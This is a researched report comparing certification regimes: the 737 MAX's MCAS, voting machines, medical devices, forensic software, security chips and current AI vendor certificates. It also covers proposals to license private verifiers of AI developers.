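From known incidents, he guesses that recent software fails about once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). He also thinks it plausible that testing whole aircraft keeps the second factor below 10⁻³. The standard would then only have to keep the chance of a dangerous flaw to 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁷/10⁻³). These rough numbers suggest that much of the safety comes from the rest of the system.

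Other features of aviation have helped the standard a lot. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and their findings shape later standards. New generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years and resemble the old ones, so a standard that changes slowly can keep up. (In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby considers this kind of standard less suitable for new problems and methods.) A few experienced companies write most of the software, and many have a safety culture that goes beyond what the rules require.

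Every airliner benefits from all of these protections at once, just as the plants in Gujarat's trial got all the reforms together. No comparable fleet has been built without the standard, and companies don't publish their internal data on faults. Rushby concludes that nobody knows exactly how well the approach works, or why. He worried that makers were outsourcing software to firms with no tradition of safety culture, which would mean the standard would have to work without some of the other protections.

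### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The FAA certified the original 737 in 1967 and the 737 MAX, its twelfth derivative, in March 2017. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that changes an aircraft need not reassess the parts those changes do not affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, later examined the MAX's certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the rule, but that the rule did not deal adequately with cumulative changes or with how systems interact.

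The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected its handling in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

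Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall, and in March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. The final limit on that movement was 2.5 degrees, according to the Indonesian accident report, which AirInsight quotes. Boeing had analysed possible failures for Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The international team found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to update its analysis.

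Within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

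Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and so did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously. It assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or only about 1.1 degrees in that time. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The final version of MCAS could reach its 2.5-degree limit in 10 seconds. The international team found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times, part of which dated back to the 1960s.

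This assumption about pilots mattered more than any of the later testing. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, because the rules don't allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure.

For a less common range of flight conditions, Boeing treated the failure as hazardous, with a permitted rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. It then multiplied the system's failure rate by a 10⁻³ chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the system could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The international team noted that this was not the industry's standard approach.

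On 29 October 2018, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of fault triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would correct the aircraft's trim each time.

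The crash had causes besides MCAS. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists nine contributing factors from the Indonesian report. The day before the crash, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft, and a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this, so the next crew did not know about it.

Within ten days of the first crash, Lion Air's, the FAA told pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself, but it grounded the MAX only after the second crash. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash came out a year after the accident. Aviation has learned much of what it knows from accident investigations, but a dangerous design can stay in service while investigators work.

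### Correct code and wrong requirements

MCAS seems to have done what its requirements specified. When the sensor indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed it down. More thorough testing against the same requirements would probably have confirmed that the code met them.

Rushby had described this weakness seven years before the first crash. He concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all flight software failures came from bad requirements, and none from programming errors. He saw a gap between the analysis of what an aircraft needs to be safe and the requirements that programmers receive. DO-178C sets strict rules for showing that code meets its requirements, but it depends on earlier work to get those requirements right.

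The MAX also had a more ordinary software fault, in an alert that was supposed to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The software activated the alert only if the airline had bought an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing blamed its supplier, but the House report found that Boeing had tested this software in July 2015 and missed the problem. Boeing noticed it in August 2017, postponed the repair and kept delivering aircraft. A working alert might have helped the pilots understand what was wrong, though it would not have stopped MCAS.

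The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The House committee's staff saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months as proof that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". That judgment is too harsh for aircraft certification in general, given its record, but it seems fair for the certification of new software that a maker adds to an old design.

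### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA can authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs and approve documents on its behalf. On the MAX, it initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, and handed over more later. The FAA first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for itself, then delegated them too. The international team believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, the design would probably have been safer.

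These employees could face pressure from the company that paid them. Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. It doesn't show that pressure changed any particular decision on MCAS.

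According to the House report, one representative agreed in 2013 to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following year, one raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not tell the FAA. Under Boeing's procedures, representatives were to try to settle such questions internally first, and the report acknowledges that not every failure to inform the FAA broke its rules.

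The committee's staff blamed "regulatory capture". But the FAA failed on MCAS in large part because its engineers did not have a full picture of the system. The better evidence of capture comes from other safety questions, including lightning protection on the 787, on which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

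The case for delegation is still strong. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. Even a much larger FAA office would have trouble doing all this work itself. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the international team did not consider the amount of delegation unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stays involved. Rushby adds that a company's own engineers may know a system better than outside reviewers.

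The MCAS case partly supports this argument. Years before the crashes, Boeing's representatives asked the right questions about the single sensor and repeated activation. The FAA needed their knowledge, but it also needed a way to hear from them without their managers' permission, and enough engineers of its own to understand what they reported.

### Delegation since the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in 2020, allows larger penalties for manufacturers that put undue pressure on employees working for the FAA, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In February 2021, while the FAA was still putting the act into effect, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure. That is little more than 1% of the price of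 one 737, based on Lion Air's 2011 order of 230 for $22 billion, or about $96 million each. Larger fines should help, but only if the FAA learns of such pressure.

Senate Commerce Committee staff, acting on whistleblowers' disclosures, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests for returning the MAX to service. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If the staff were right, Boeing gamed a test of the same assumption about pilots' reaction times that had already proved wrong.

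News reports that Boeing can "self-certify" again are about checking individual aircraft, not approving designs. The FAA must confirm that each new aircraft is airworthy before delivery. It stopped letting Boeing do this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors did the checks in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing because the two groups' findings had been similar (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

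Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare Boeing's inspections with the FAA's, and gave much better evidence than Boeing's assurances. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and they may be less careful when the comparison ends. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The comparison also shows little about whether Boeing's representatives would speak up about a dangerous design, because these inspections check aircraft against a design the FAA has already approved.

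The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including an update of the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology in old designs. In October 2026 the FAA certified another derivative, the 737 MAX 10. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet.

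## What the seven regimes have in common and where they differ

The FAA examines a whole aircraft before it may carry passengers, while New York's medical examiner rewrote its DNA software without telling the commission that had approved it. The other regimes fall between these two in how strict their oversight is.

| Regime | What is certified | Who pays | Clearest evidence of defects caught | Clearest escaped defect | Who found it | How updates are treated |
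|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voting machines | A voting system in a fixed version | Manufacturer pays the laboratory | A laboratory saw a scanner accept a ballot without counting it | Scanners left valid ballots out of their totals | Tennessee election officials | New tests for large changes, a short review for small ones |
| US health records | A product before hospitals set it up | Vendor | No public figures | 16 drug codes typed in for the test (alleged) | Whistleblower outside the company | Vendor tests the product in real use |
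| US medical devices | A device for a stated use | Manufacturer pays the FDA a fee | FDA staff redid inadequate private reviews | 43 of 903 AI devices recalled, for mixed reasons | Recall studies don't say | New submission, or a plan approved in advance |
| European medical devices | A device and its maker's quality system | Manufacturer pays a certifier it chooses | Some certifiers refused implants that others then approved | Industrial silicone in breast implants | French regulators | Annual checks on the maker |
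| Forensic tools | An instrument model or a laboratory's method | Varies; defendants often pay for re-checks | No public figures | DNA program discarded data without reporting it | Defence expert with court-ordered access | Often left to the laboratory |
| Security chips and encryption | A fixed version, against stated claims | Vendor | Flaws in 61% of encryption modules tested (2011) | Weak keys in about a billion chips | Czech researchers | New tests and a long queue for review |
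| Aircraft | The whole aircraft | Manufacturer, whose staff do much of the checking | A long safety record, but no count of faults | MCAS on the 737 MAX | Accident investigators | Reassess only what the change affects |

Only the encryption programme has published how often its laboratories found faults before sale. The others surely catch some too, but without such figures nobody can rank the seven by how well they work.

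### How the defects got through

At least 13 escaped defects in these regimes have a known cause, and they came through all four escape routes:

- **Missed by the test (five):** the Tennessee scanners, a ballot scanner in Ohio, the memory overflow in New Jersey's breath tester, the first known STRmix fault and the 737 MAX's missing alert.
- **Not covered by the standard (three):** the flaws in Georgia's touchscreens, MCAS, and drug warnings that hospitals had switched off.
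- **Staleness (three):** the change to New York's DNA program and the two flaws in Infineon's chips.
- **Gaming or deception (two):** eClinicalWorks, if the government's allegations are true, and the French breast implants.

Missed tests are therefore the most common route, although some cases could be classified differently. The Infineon flaws were in the chips from the start and only the attacks were new, so they could also count as missed tests. MCAS was partly a case of staleness, because Boeing did not update its safety analysis after the redesign.

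Most of the faults that tests missed appeared only in unusual conditions. The breath tester's overflow occurred only with a third breath, and the STRmix fault only with an odd mixture of three or four people's DNA. In Tennessee, the trouble began with an error in reading a QR code, according to the *Engineer Change Order (ECO) Analysis Form* by the test laboratory Pro V&V. The repair made the scanner reset its "provisional" flag for every ballot, which suggests that one bad code had affected the ballots after it. Repeating ordinary cases would not have exposed any of these faults, so a tester has to try odd combinations or read the code.

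In 2010, certified ES&S scanners froze at random while Cuyahoga County, Ohio, was preparing for an election. The Election Assistance Commission's *Formal Investigation Report* (2011) found that they also failed to log events and misread long ballots inserted crookedly, and that all three faults violated the standard the scanners had passed. But the standard was lenient, requiring an average of only 163 hours between failures. The county's more than 1,000 scanners could have had about 90 failures on a 15-hour election day and still met it.

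Gaps in the standard come second by number but first by harm, because MCAS contributed to 346 deaths.

The hospital case shows how large such a gap can be. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) found that a drug database scored 94% with every warning enabled but averaged 65.7% in the hospitals using it in 2018. Individual hospitals scored from 24% to 100%. Hospitals averaged 81% on orders that could have killed the patient. Certification never examined the hospitals' own settings, because testing every installation was impractical.

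The choice of records vendor explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores, but two of the five researchers worked for the company that sells the database, which has an interest in blaming hospitals rather than its product. *National Trends*, which covered many more hospitals and databases, put the figure at 9.9%. By either estimate, a hospital can learn little about the safety of its own system from knowing only which certified product it bought.

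Gaming comes last, but it is probably undercounted, because successful cheating looks like an ordinary pass.

### Who found the defects

In seven of these 13 cases, users, outsiders with access or a whistleblower found the defect that certifiers had missed, which narrowly supports the common claim that these groups find most such defects. Users found four: the two scanner faults, the STRmix fault and the hospitals' missing warnings, which hospitals discovered by running an outside group's test. Experts with court-ordered access found the flaws in Georgia's touchscreens and New York's DNA program, and a whistleblower reported eClinicalWorks.

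Independent researchers found the two chip flaws without any special access. Accident investigators exposed MCAS, French regulators exposed the implants, and Boeing found its own missing alert. An expert working for the breath tester's manufacturer found the overflow, but he did so during a court-ordered review.

Even this narrow majority may be misleading, because people study the famous failures. A company that finds its own fault and fixes it in the next release causes no lawsuit or headline. In 2002, laboratories found security flaws in 80 encryption modules, and hardly anyone outside the industry heard about them. The studies of medical recalls, security certificates and hospital tests avoid this bias because they did not start from scandals. They confirm that defects regularly get through, but they don't record who noticed each one first. The evidence therefore supports only the claim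 that outsiders and users found most of the escaped defects that became well known.

Certifiers can also find defects after approval if they look. In the Ohio case, it was a review of the county's system logs that showed that events were missing. Separately, a laboratory testing a later version saw a scanner take in a ballot without counting it. (The commission did not list this among the faults it had substantiated.)

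### How strong the evidence on capture is

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that auditors' incentives can distort what they report. But it could not separate the effect of payment from the effects of its other reforms, and Duflo and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to other sectors. In 2013 they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they had no full-scale example to compare with the trial.

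Statistical studies without randomisation come next. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners were much less likely to return to an emissions station that had failed their vehicle. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. These studies link leniency to money, a link that a theory of capture depends on, but none of them is about software.

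Official inquiries are closer to the subject but harder to generalise from. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX had internal documents and Boeing's survey of its representatives. British MPs found that implant makers had taken rejected products to a second certifier. Such inquiries can show how pressure worked in a particular case, but they usually begin after something has gone wrong, so they provide little evidence of how common such pressure is.

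The weakest evidence is the argument that a certifier must be lenient because its client pays. It applies to both voting-machine laboratories and chip evaluators and is a good reason to investigate them, but it does not establish that either has been lenient.

Capture is also easy to confuse with other reasons a bad product gets certified. A captured certifier should be more lenient when it has more to gain, as Gujarat's auditors were when the plant paid them. An incompetent certifier makes mistakes whoever the client is. Ciber, the voting-machine laboratory that could not document its own tests, looks more like this. If the standard is too narrow, a second laboratory with no financial interest would pass the product too, as probably happened with Georgia's touchscreens. If the vendor lied, an honest certifier would have refused the real product had it seen it, which fits the French implants.

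These tests don't establish capture as the main cause of any of the 13 escaped defects. MCAS comes closest, because Boeing employees acting for the FAA kept their concerns inside the company, but the FAA also lacked basic information about the system. Capture could still have gone unnoticed, because outsiders seldom see how a certifier reached its decision. Gujarat's auditors, for example, looked compliant on paper until someone repeated their measurements. Still, a proposal to fix certification only by changing who pays relies on the least certain of the four explanations.

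### Three ways to treat an update

The strictest rule is to recertify every change, and its main drawback is delay. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *ESS Formal Investigation Anomaly Status Chart*, the ES&S system used in Ohio spent two years and four months in testing before its first certificate. A modification then took two months and fixed one of the four faults under investigation. The next version, meant to fix all four, was already in testing when the county's scanners froze, but it wasn't certified until March 2011, almost a year after the freezes became public.

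Even after the delay, the repair was faulty. When the county installed the new version that June, a commission engineer saw scanners misread crooked ballots again. The fixes had also introduced new faults.

Recertification can be much quicker if the certifier separates small changes from large ones. In the Tennessee case, the manufacturer supplied its repair on 18 February 2022, and the Election Assistance Commission (2022) had tested and accepted it by 1 April. But someone may call a large change small, as New York's medical examiner did with its DNA software. Boeing, after changing MCAS, saw no need to redo its analysis of the system.

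A regulator can instead approve planned changes in advance, as the FDA does. Both sides then do more work at the start, when they must agree on how to test a version that does not exist yet. Unforeseen repairs still need another route, and few manufacturers have used these plans so far.

The third approach is to check outcomes in use, whatever version is running. The Leapfrog Group's drug-safety test for hospitals is an example. Most hospitals complete it in two to three hours, according to *National Trends*, and almost 3,000 took it in 2024. The test includes harmless orders, so a hospital can't get a good score by having its system warn about everything. It also covers what certification left out, including local settings and later updates. Co and colleagues judged that the certification programme's own checks after installation "were never effective".

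Checking outcomes is a much worse safeguard when the outcome is the harm itself. Half of the AI device recalls that Ren and colleagues studied came more than 458 days after authorisation, and doctors were using the devices in the meantime. Election officials are better placed, because they can recount paper ballots before the winner takes office. A long wait for recertification is easier to justify where a failure can't be undone, as in an aircraft, provided the old version is safe to use or can stay out of service.

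### Why some mistakes last longer

MCAS was in service for about 17 months before the first crash. New York's DNA program discarded data for more than five years before a defence expert read the code, and one of the chip flaws went unnoticed for 14 years. The aircraft had by far the most thorough certification of the three, but that alone doesn't explain why its flaw came to light sooner. The DNA program's errors were also harder to notice than a crash, because a wrong likelihood ratio looks just like a right one.

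Someone also has to investigate failures. Aviation authorities do this after every accident, but in criminal cases the job falls largely to defendants. Makers of certified voting machines must report malfunctions to the Election Assistance Commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems*, but the commission's inquiry into the Ohio scanners began with a newspaper article. The article appeared six months after ES&S had sent some customers a bulletin about misread ballots.

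Secrecy matters most where a vendor might prepare for the test. The records programme published its scripts, while Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different but equally difficult test. However, Raji and colleagues cite a study of nursing homes in which unannounced inspections gave better information about care, but announced ones could be better for finding organisational problems. A secret test would not have helped with MCAS, because the requirements were wrong.

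Finally, a certifier that learns of a defect may still be unable to withdraw the certificate in practice. The Election Assistance Commission's *Notice of Non-Compliance* (2012) to ES&S came almost 22 months after the Ohio scanners froze. It announced only an intention to decertify the system, and the manufacturer still had the right to propose a remedy and be heard. Some delay is fair to the company and protects counties that have an election to run and no other machines. Estonia could suspend the certificates on its identity cards within about ten weeks of learning of the chip flaw, in part because cardholders had a replacement ready.

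## Certificates that AI vendors can obtain today

A hospital that asks an AI vendor for proof of quality in late 2026 may receive several documents, but most cover the vendor's procedures or computer security. AIUC-1, a scheme for AI agents, comes closest to testing the product.

| Document | What someone examines | What a buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages AI risks | An outside auditor found that the company has procedures and follows them |
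| SOC 2 Type II report | Chosen security and privacy controls over a set period | Whether those controls worked in the cases the auditor sampled |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and its vendor's policies | Testers attacked the agent, and the vendor responded to what they found |
| Joint Commission certificate | How a healthcare organisation uses AI | Nothing about the vendor |
| EU declaration of conformity (not yet required) | A high-risk AI system | The vendor, sometimes with an outside assessor, judges that the system meets the law |

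### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to CEPA, a policy think tank, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certifiers audit companies against it. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for these certifiers since 2025.

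The company decides which products and teams the certificate will cover. It then looks for gaps in its procedures, which takes one to three months according to Explore Agentic, an online glossary. In the first stage of the audit, the certifier reads the company's AI policy, risk assessments and list of controls. In the second stage, auditors interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. For software that reads scans, they might ask for the risk assessment on missed tumours and the log of complaints, but they would not normally run the software on scans.

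If the auditors find a serious gap, the company must correct it before receiving the certificate. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return every year for a smaller surveillance audit and repeat the full audit at the end.

Openlayer, which sells AI testing software, says that certification takes six to 12 months and that the first audit costs from $5,000 to more than $30,000. At a hypothetical rate of $2,000 a day, $5,000 pays for two and a half days of an auditor's work. That may be enough to review a small start-up's paperwork, but Gujarat's pollution auditors also worked for low fees, and many skipped the measurements.

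A large company can have only part of its AI work certified, so the scope of a certificate matters. IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*). Microsoft's covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that also offers other companies' models (Enterprise AI World, *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*). Amazon's cloud business and Google also hold certificates for parts of their AI operations.

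Anthropic has been listed in a public registry of certificate holders since October 2025, but its entry, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), doesn't give the certificate's scope or the certifier. Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and covers its consumer products on a separate page. A buyer would have to request the certificate to see its exact scope.

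CEPA also names OpenAI as a holder, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, does not list ISO/IEC 42001. If CEPA is mistaken, the error may come from Microsoft's certificate, which covers OpenAI models that run on Azure. That certificate gives customers who use those models some evidence of how Microsoft manages the service, but none of how OpenAI trained the models.

### SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

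SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls, written under the standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period. For example, if a company promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day, the auditor might pick 25 people who left and check when each lost access.

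Security is the only compulsory category of the five, and the company chooses which of the others to include. The latest report in OpenAI's *Trust Portal* covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 2025 to June 2026. It leaves out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. That category is the closest to the hospital's question about missed tumours, although an accountant testing it would probably not measure a model's error rate either.

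These reports are worth little if the auditor doesn't test the controls. In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of fabricating evidence and steering customers to audit firms that approved whatever they received. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accuser claimed that audit conclusions were written before the observation periods ended. Well-known AI start-ups are among the companies affected.

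Delve denies this. It says independent auditors write the reports, customers can choose their auditors, and the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

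The allegations remain unproven. The evidence that is easiest to check is an analysis of leaked reports, which found nearly identical wording in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. The auditor's conclusion was the same in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word. Auditors often use standard phrases, so similar wording is weaker evidence than it may seem. But if the leaked reports are genuine, the repeated error suggests that nobody was reading them closely.

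The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It has also changed how accounting firms inspect each other's SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across clients breach professional standards, and that an inspector who reads just one file will often miss this. Where the risk seems high, inspectors may now compare about five files from different partners. Customers may also miss copying, because they usually see only one report from each vendor and a copied report can look normal on its own.

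### AIUC-1 for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, such as a hospital's booking system. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also insures agents. As the audit firm Schellman describes the process, AIUC first helps the vendor fix gaps in its policies and technical protections, then tests the agent for false answers, data leaks, harmful outputs and unsafe use of other software. AIUC also tries prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read. Schellman then examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard.

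According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, vendors are supposed to address any weaknesses that testers find before the certificate is issued. The Cloud Security Alliance says testers attack the agent again every quarter. Quarterly testing is much more frequent than an annual audit, but if a vendor changes its model every month, two of every three versions would still go untested. A buyer should check that the report names the agent, model version and connected software that the buyer will use.

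Agents are also hard to test thoroughly. The auditor Shea Brown says that an outside auditor can often do little more than attack an agent, or test its components separately and then judge whether the whole is probably safe (*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed private verifiers for AI). Testing components separately can miss dangerous interactions between them, as it can in aircraft.

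AIUC has several roles that can conflict. It helps vendors prepare, tests their agents and sells them insurance, whereas European rules forbid medical device certifiers from advising the companies they assess. Schellman does the audit, which reduces the problem, but its decision still relies partly on tests that AIUC ran. AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, since it would have to pay for losses caused by a bad agent. This argument is reasonable when a vendor has a large policy, but weak when the vendor buys no insurance from AIUC.

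### Healthcare certificates

In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The certificate builds on guidance the commission wrote with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the five areas the certificate covers: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and staff training and transparency.

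Only healthcare organisations can obtain this certificate. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the programme does not evaluate AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. A vendor that lists a certified hospital as a customer has therefore shown nothing about its own software.

Certifying the user still makes sense because a product's safety depends partly on the hospital's own settings, as it does with drug warnings. A hospital that monitors its AI properly could notice when poor settings cause trouble. But hospitals will have less information from vendors to check against once the federal model cards are abolished on 28 December.

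### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to show that the systems comply before selling them. For most uses on the act's high-risk list, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, the vendor does the assessment itself and signs a declaration.

Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance or infer emotions, are the exception on that list. Their vendors may assess themselves only if they fully apply European standards the Commission has recognised or specifications it has issued. Otherwise they need a notified body, the type of outside assessor that certifies medical devices in Europe. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, generally counts as high-risk only if the product already needs an outside assessment. The notified body then checks the AI requirements too.

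An outside assessor will usually check software that reads hospital scans, but will not check software that rejects thousands of job applicants. Both will carry the CE mark, and buyers can tell that an outsider was involved if a notified body's number appears beside it.

None of these duties applies yet. CEPA reports that the EU has postponed some of the act's most demanding requirements. They will apply to the listed uses from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028.

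The European standards bodies published their first standard for the act in July 2026. It covers how vendors of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls, so following it would not on its own exempt a biometrics vendor from the outside assessment. Once the Commission recognises the standard, vendors that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide this presumption, and CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards, which small vendors may struggle to afford.

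### Whether these certificates have caught anything

There seems to be no public record of any of these certificates catching a defect in an AI product. Testing has probably found some, because AIUC-1's testers look for weaknesses that vendors then have to deal with. The US encryption programme has published how many faults its testers found, but none of these schemes seems to do so. AIUC could publish such a count without naming any vendor.

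Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) find in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that most methods for evaluating AI systems lack evidence that they work. They designed their own method, which combines interviews with a review of data, models and test results. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. This is encouraging, but they tested their own method on only two systems, and they acknowledge that a one-off audit might have found similar problems.

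Brown told Fathom that no firm standard defines sufficient testing and that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told Fathom that she has to help every client define a good result. Both sell such services and would benefit from a larger market, but admitting that customers can't recognise competent work does little to help them sell it today.

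### Why weak vendors may want a certificate most

A certificate can mislead buyers even if the test rejects many careless vendors. Suppose there are 100 careful AI vendors and 100 careless ones. Only 30 of the careful vendors apply for a certificate, because many already have a good reputation, but 80 of the careless ones apply. The test passes every careful applicant and rejects half of the careless ones. That leaves 30 careful and 40 careless vendors with a certificate, so 57% of certified vendors are careless, compared with 46% of uncertified vendors (60 of 130).

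Economists call this adverse selection. In this example, the certificate is a good sign only if the test rejects more than 62.5% of the 80 careless applicants, so that fewer than 30 of them pass.

Edelman's study of web privacy seals suggests that the problem can grow over time. He found no untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were untrustworthy in January 2006. He judged past members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. He suggests that some users are slow to learn, so a seal's early reputation can keep attracting worse companies for years.

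TRUSTe rarely revoked certificates. Edelman cites a report that it revoked two in ten years, and found that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led TRUSTe to require a change. TRUSTe said in 2006 that complaints led to severe sanctions, including the public expulsion of the company Gratis Internet. By Edelman's account, TRUSTe had earlier investigated that company and cleared it.

The stricter rival, BBBOnLine, issued only 631 privacy seals, built up a backlog and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. A strict AI certificate could also fail to attract enough vendors unless customers or regulators demand it.

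No one seems to have compared certified and uncertified AI vendors in this way. The best-known holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are large companies that can spare staff for compliance, so today's holders may well be better than average. But TRUSTe also started with reputable members, and an inexpensive certificate that Microsoft and Anthropic hold could be very attractive to a vendor with little other evidence that it is trustworthy. Researchers could test for adverse selection by running the same attacks on certified and uncertified agents.

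## Laws and bills that would license private verifiers of AI developers

AIUC wrote its own standard for AI agents, and vendors can ignore it. Several American legislators want government to decide how safe AI developers must be and to license private firms to check whether they are. These firms are usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers would either have to hire an IVO or gain some legal advantage by hiring one.

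### The case for private verifiers

The scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this idea as "regulatory markets". AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes these as markets in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds accountable for safety. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

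Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them do, and that rules written in advance soon go out of date. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the leading federal bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Voting machine certification supports the point about speed, since the first certificate under the current federal guidelines came more than four years after the guidelines were adopted.

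Supporters also expect competition to make verifiers better. This is less convincing, because developers could choose a more lenient verifier, as some implant makers did in Europe. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", which would in principle punish the lenient ones.

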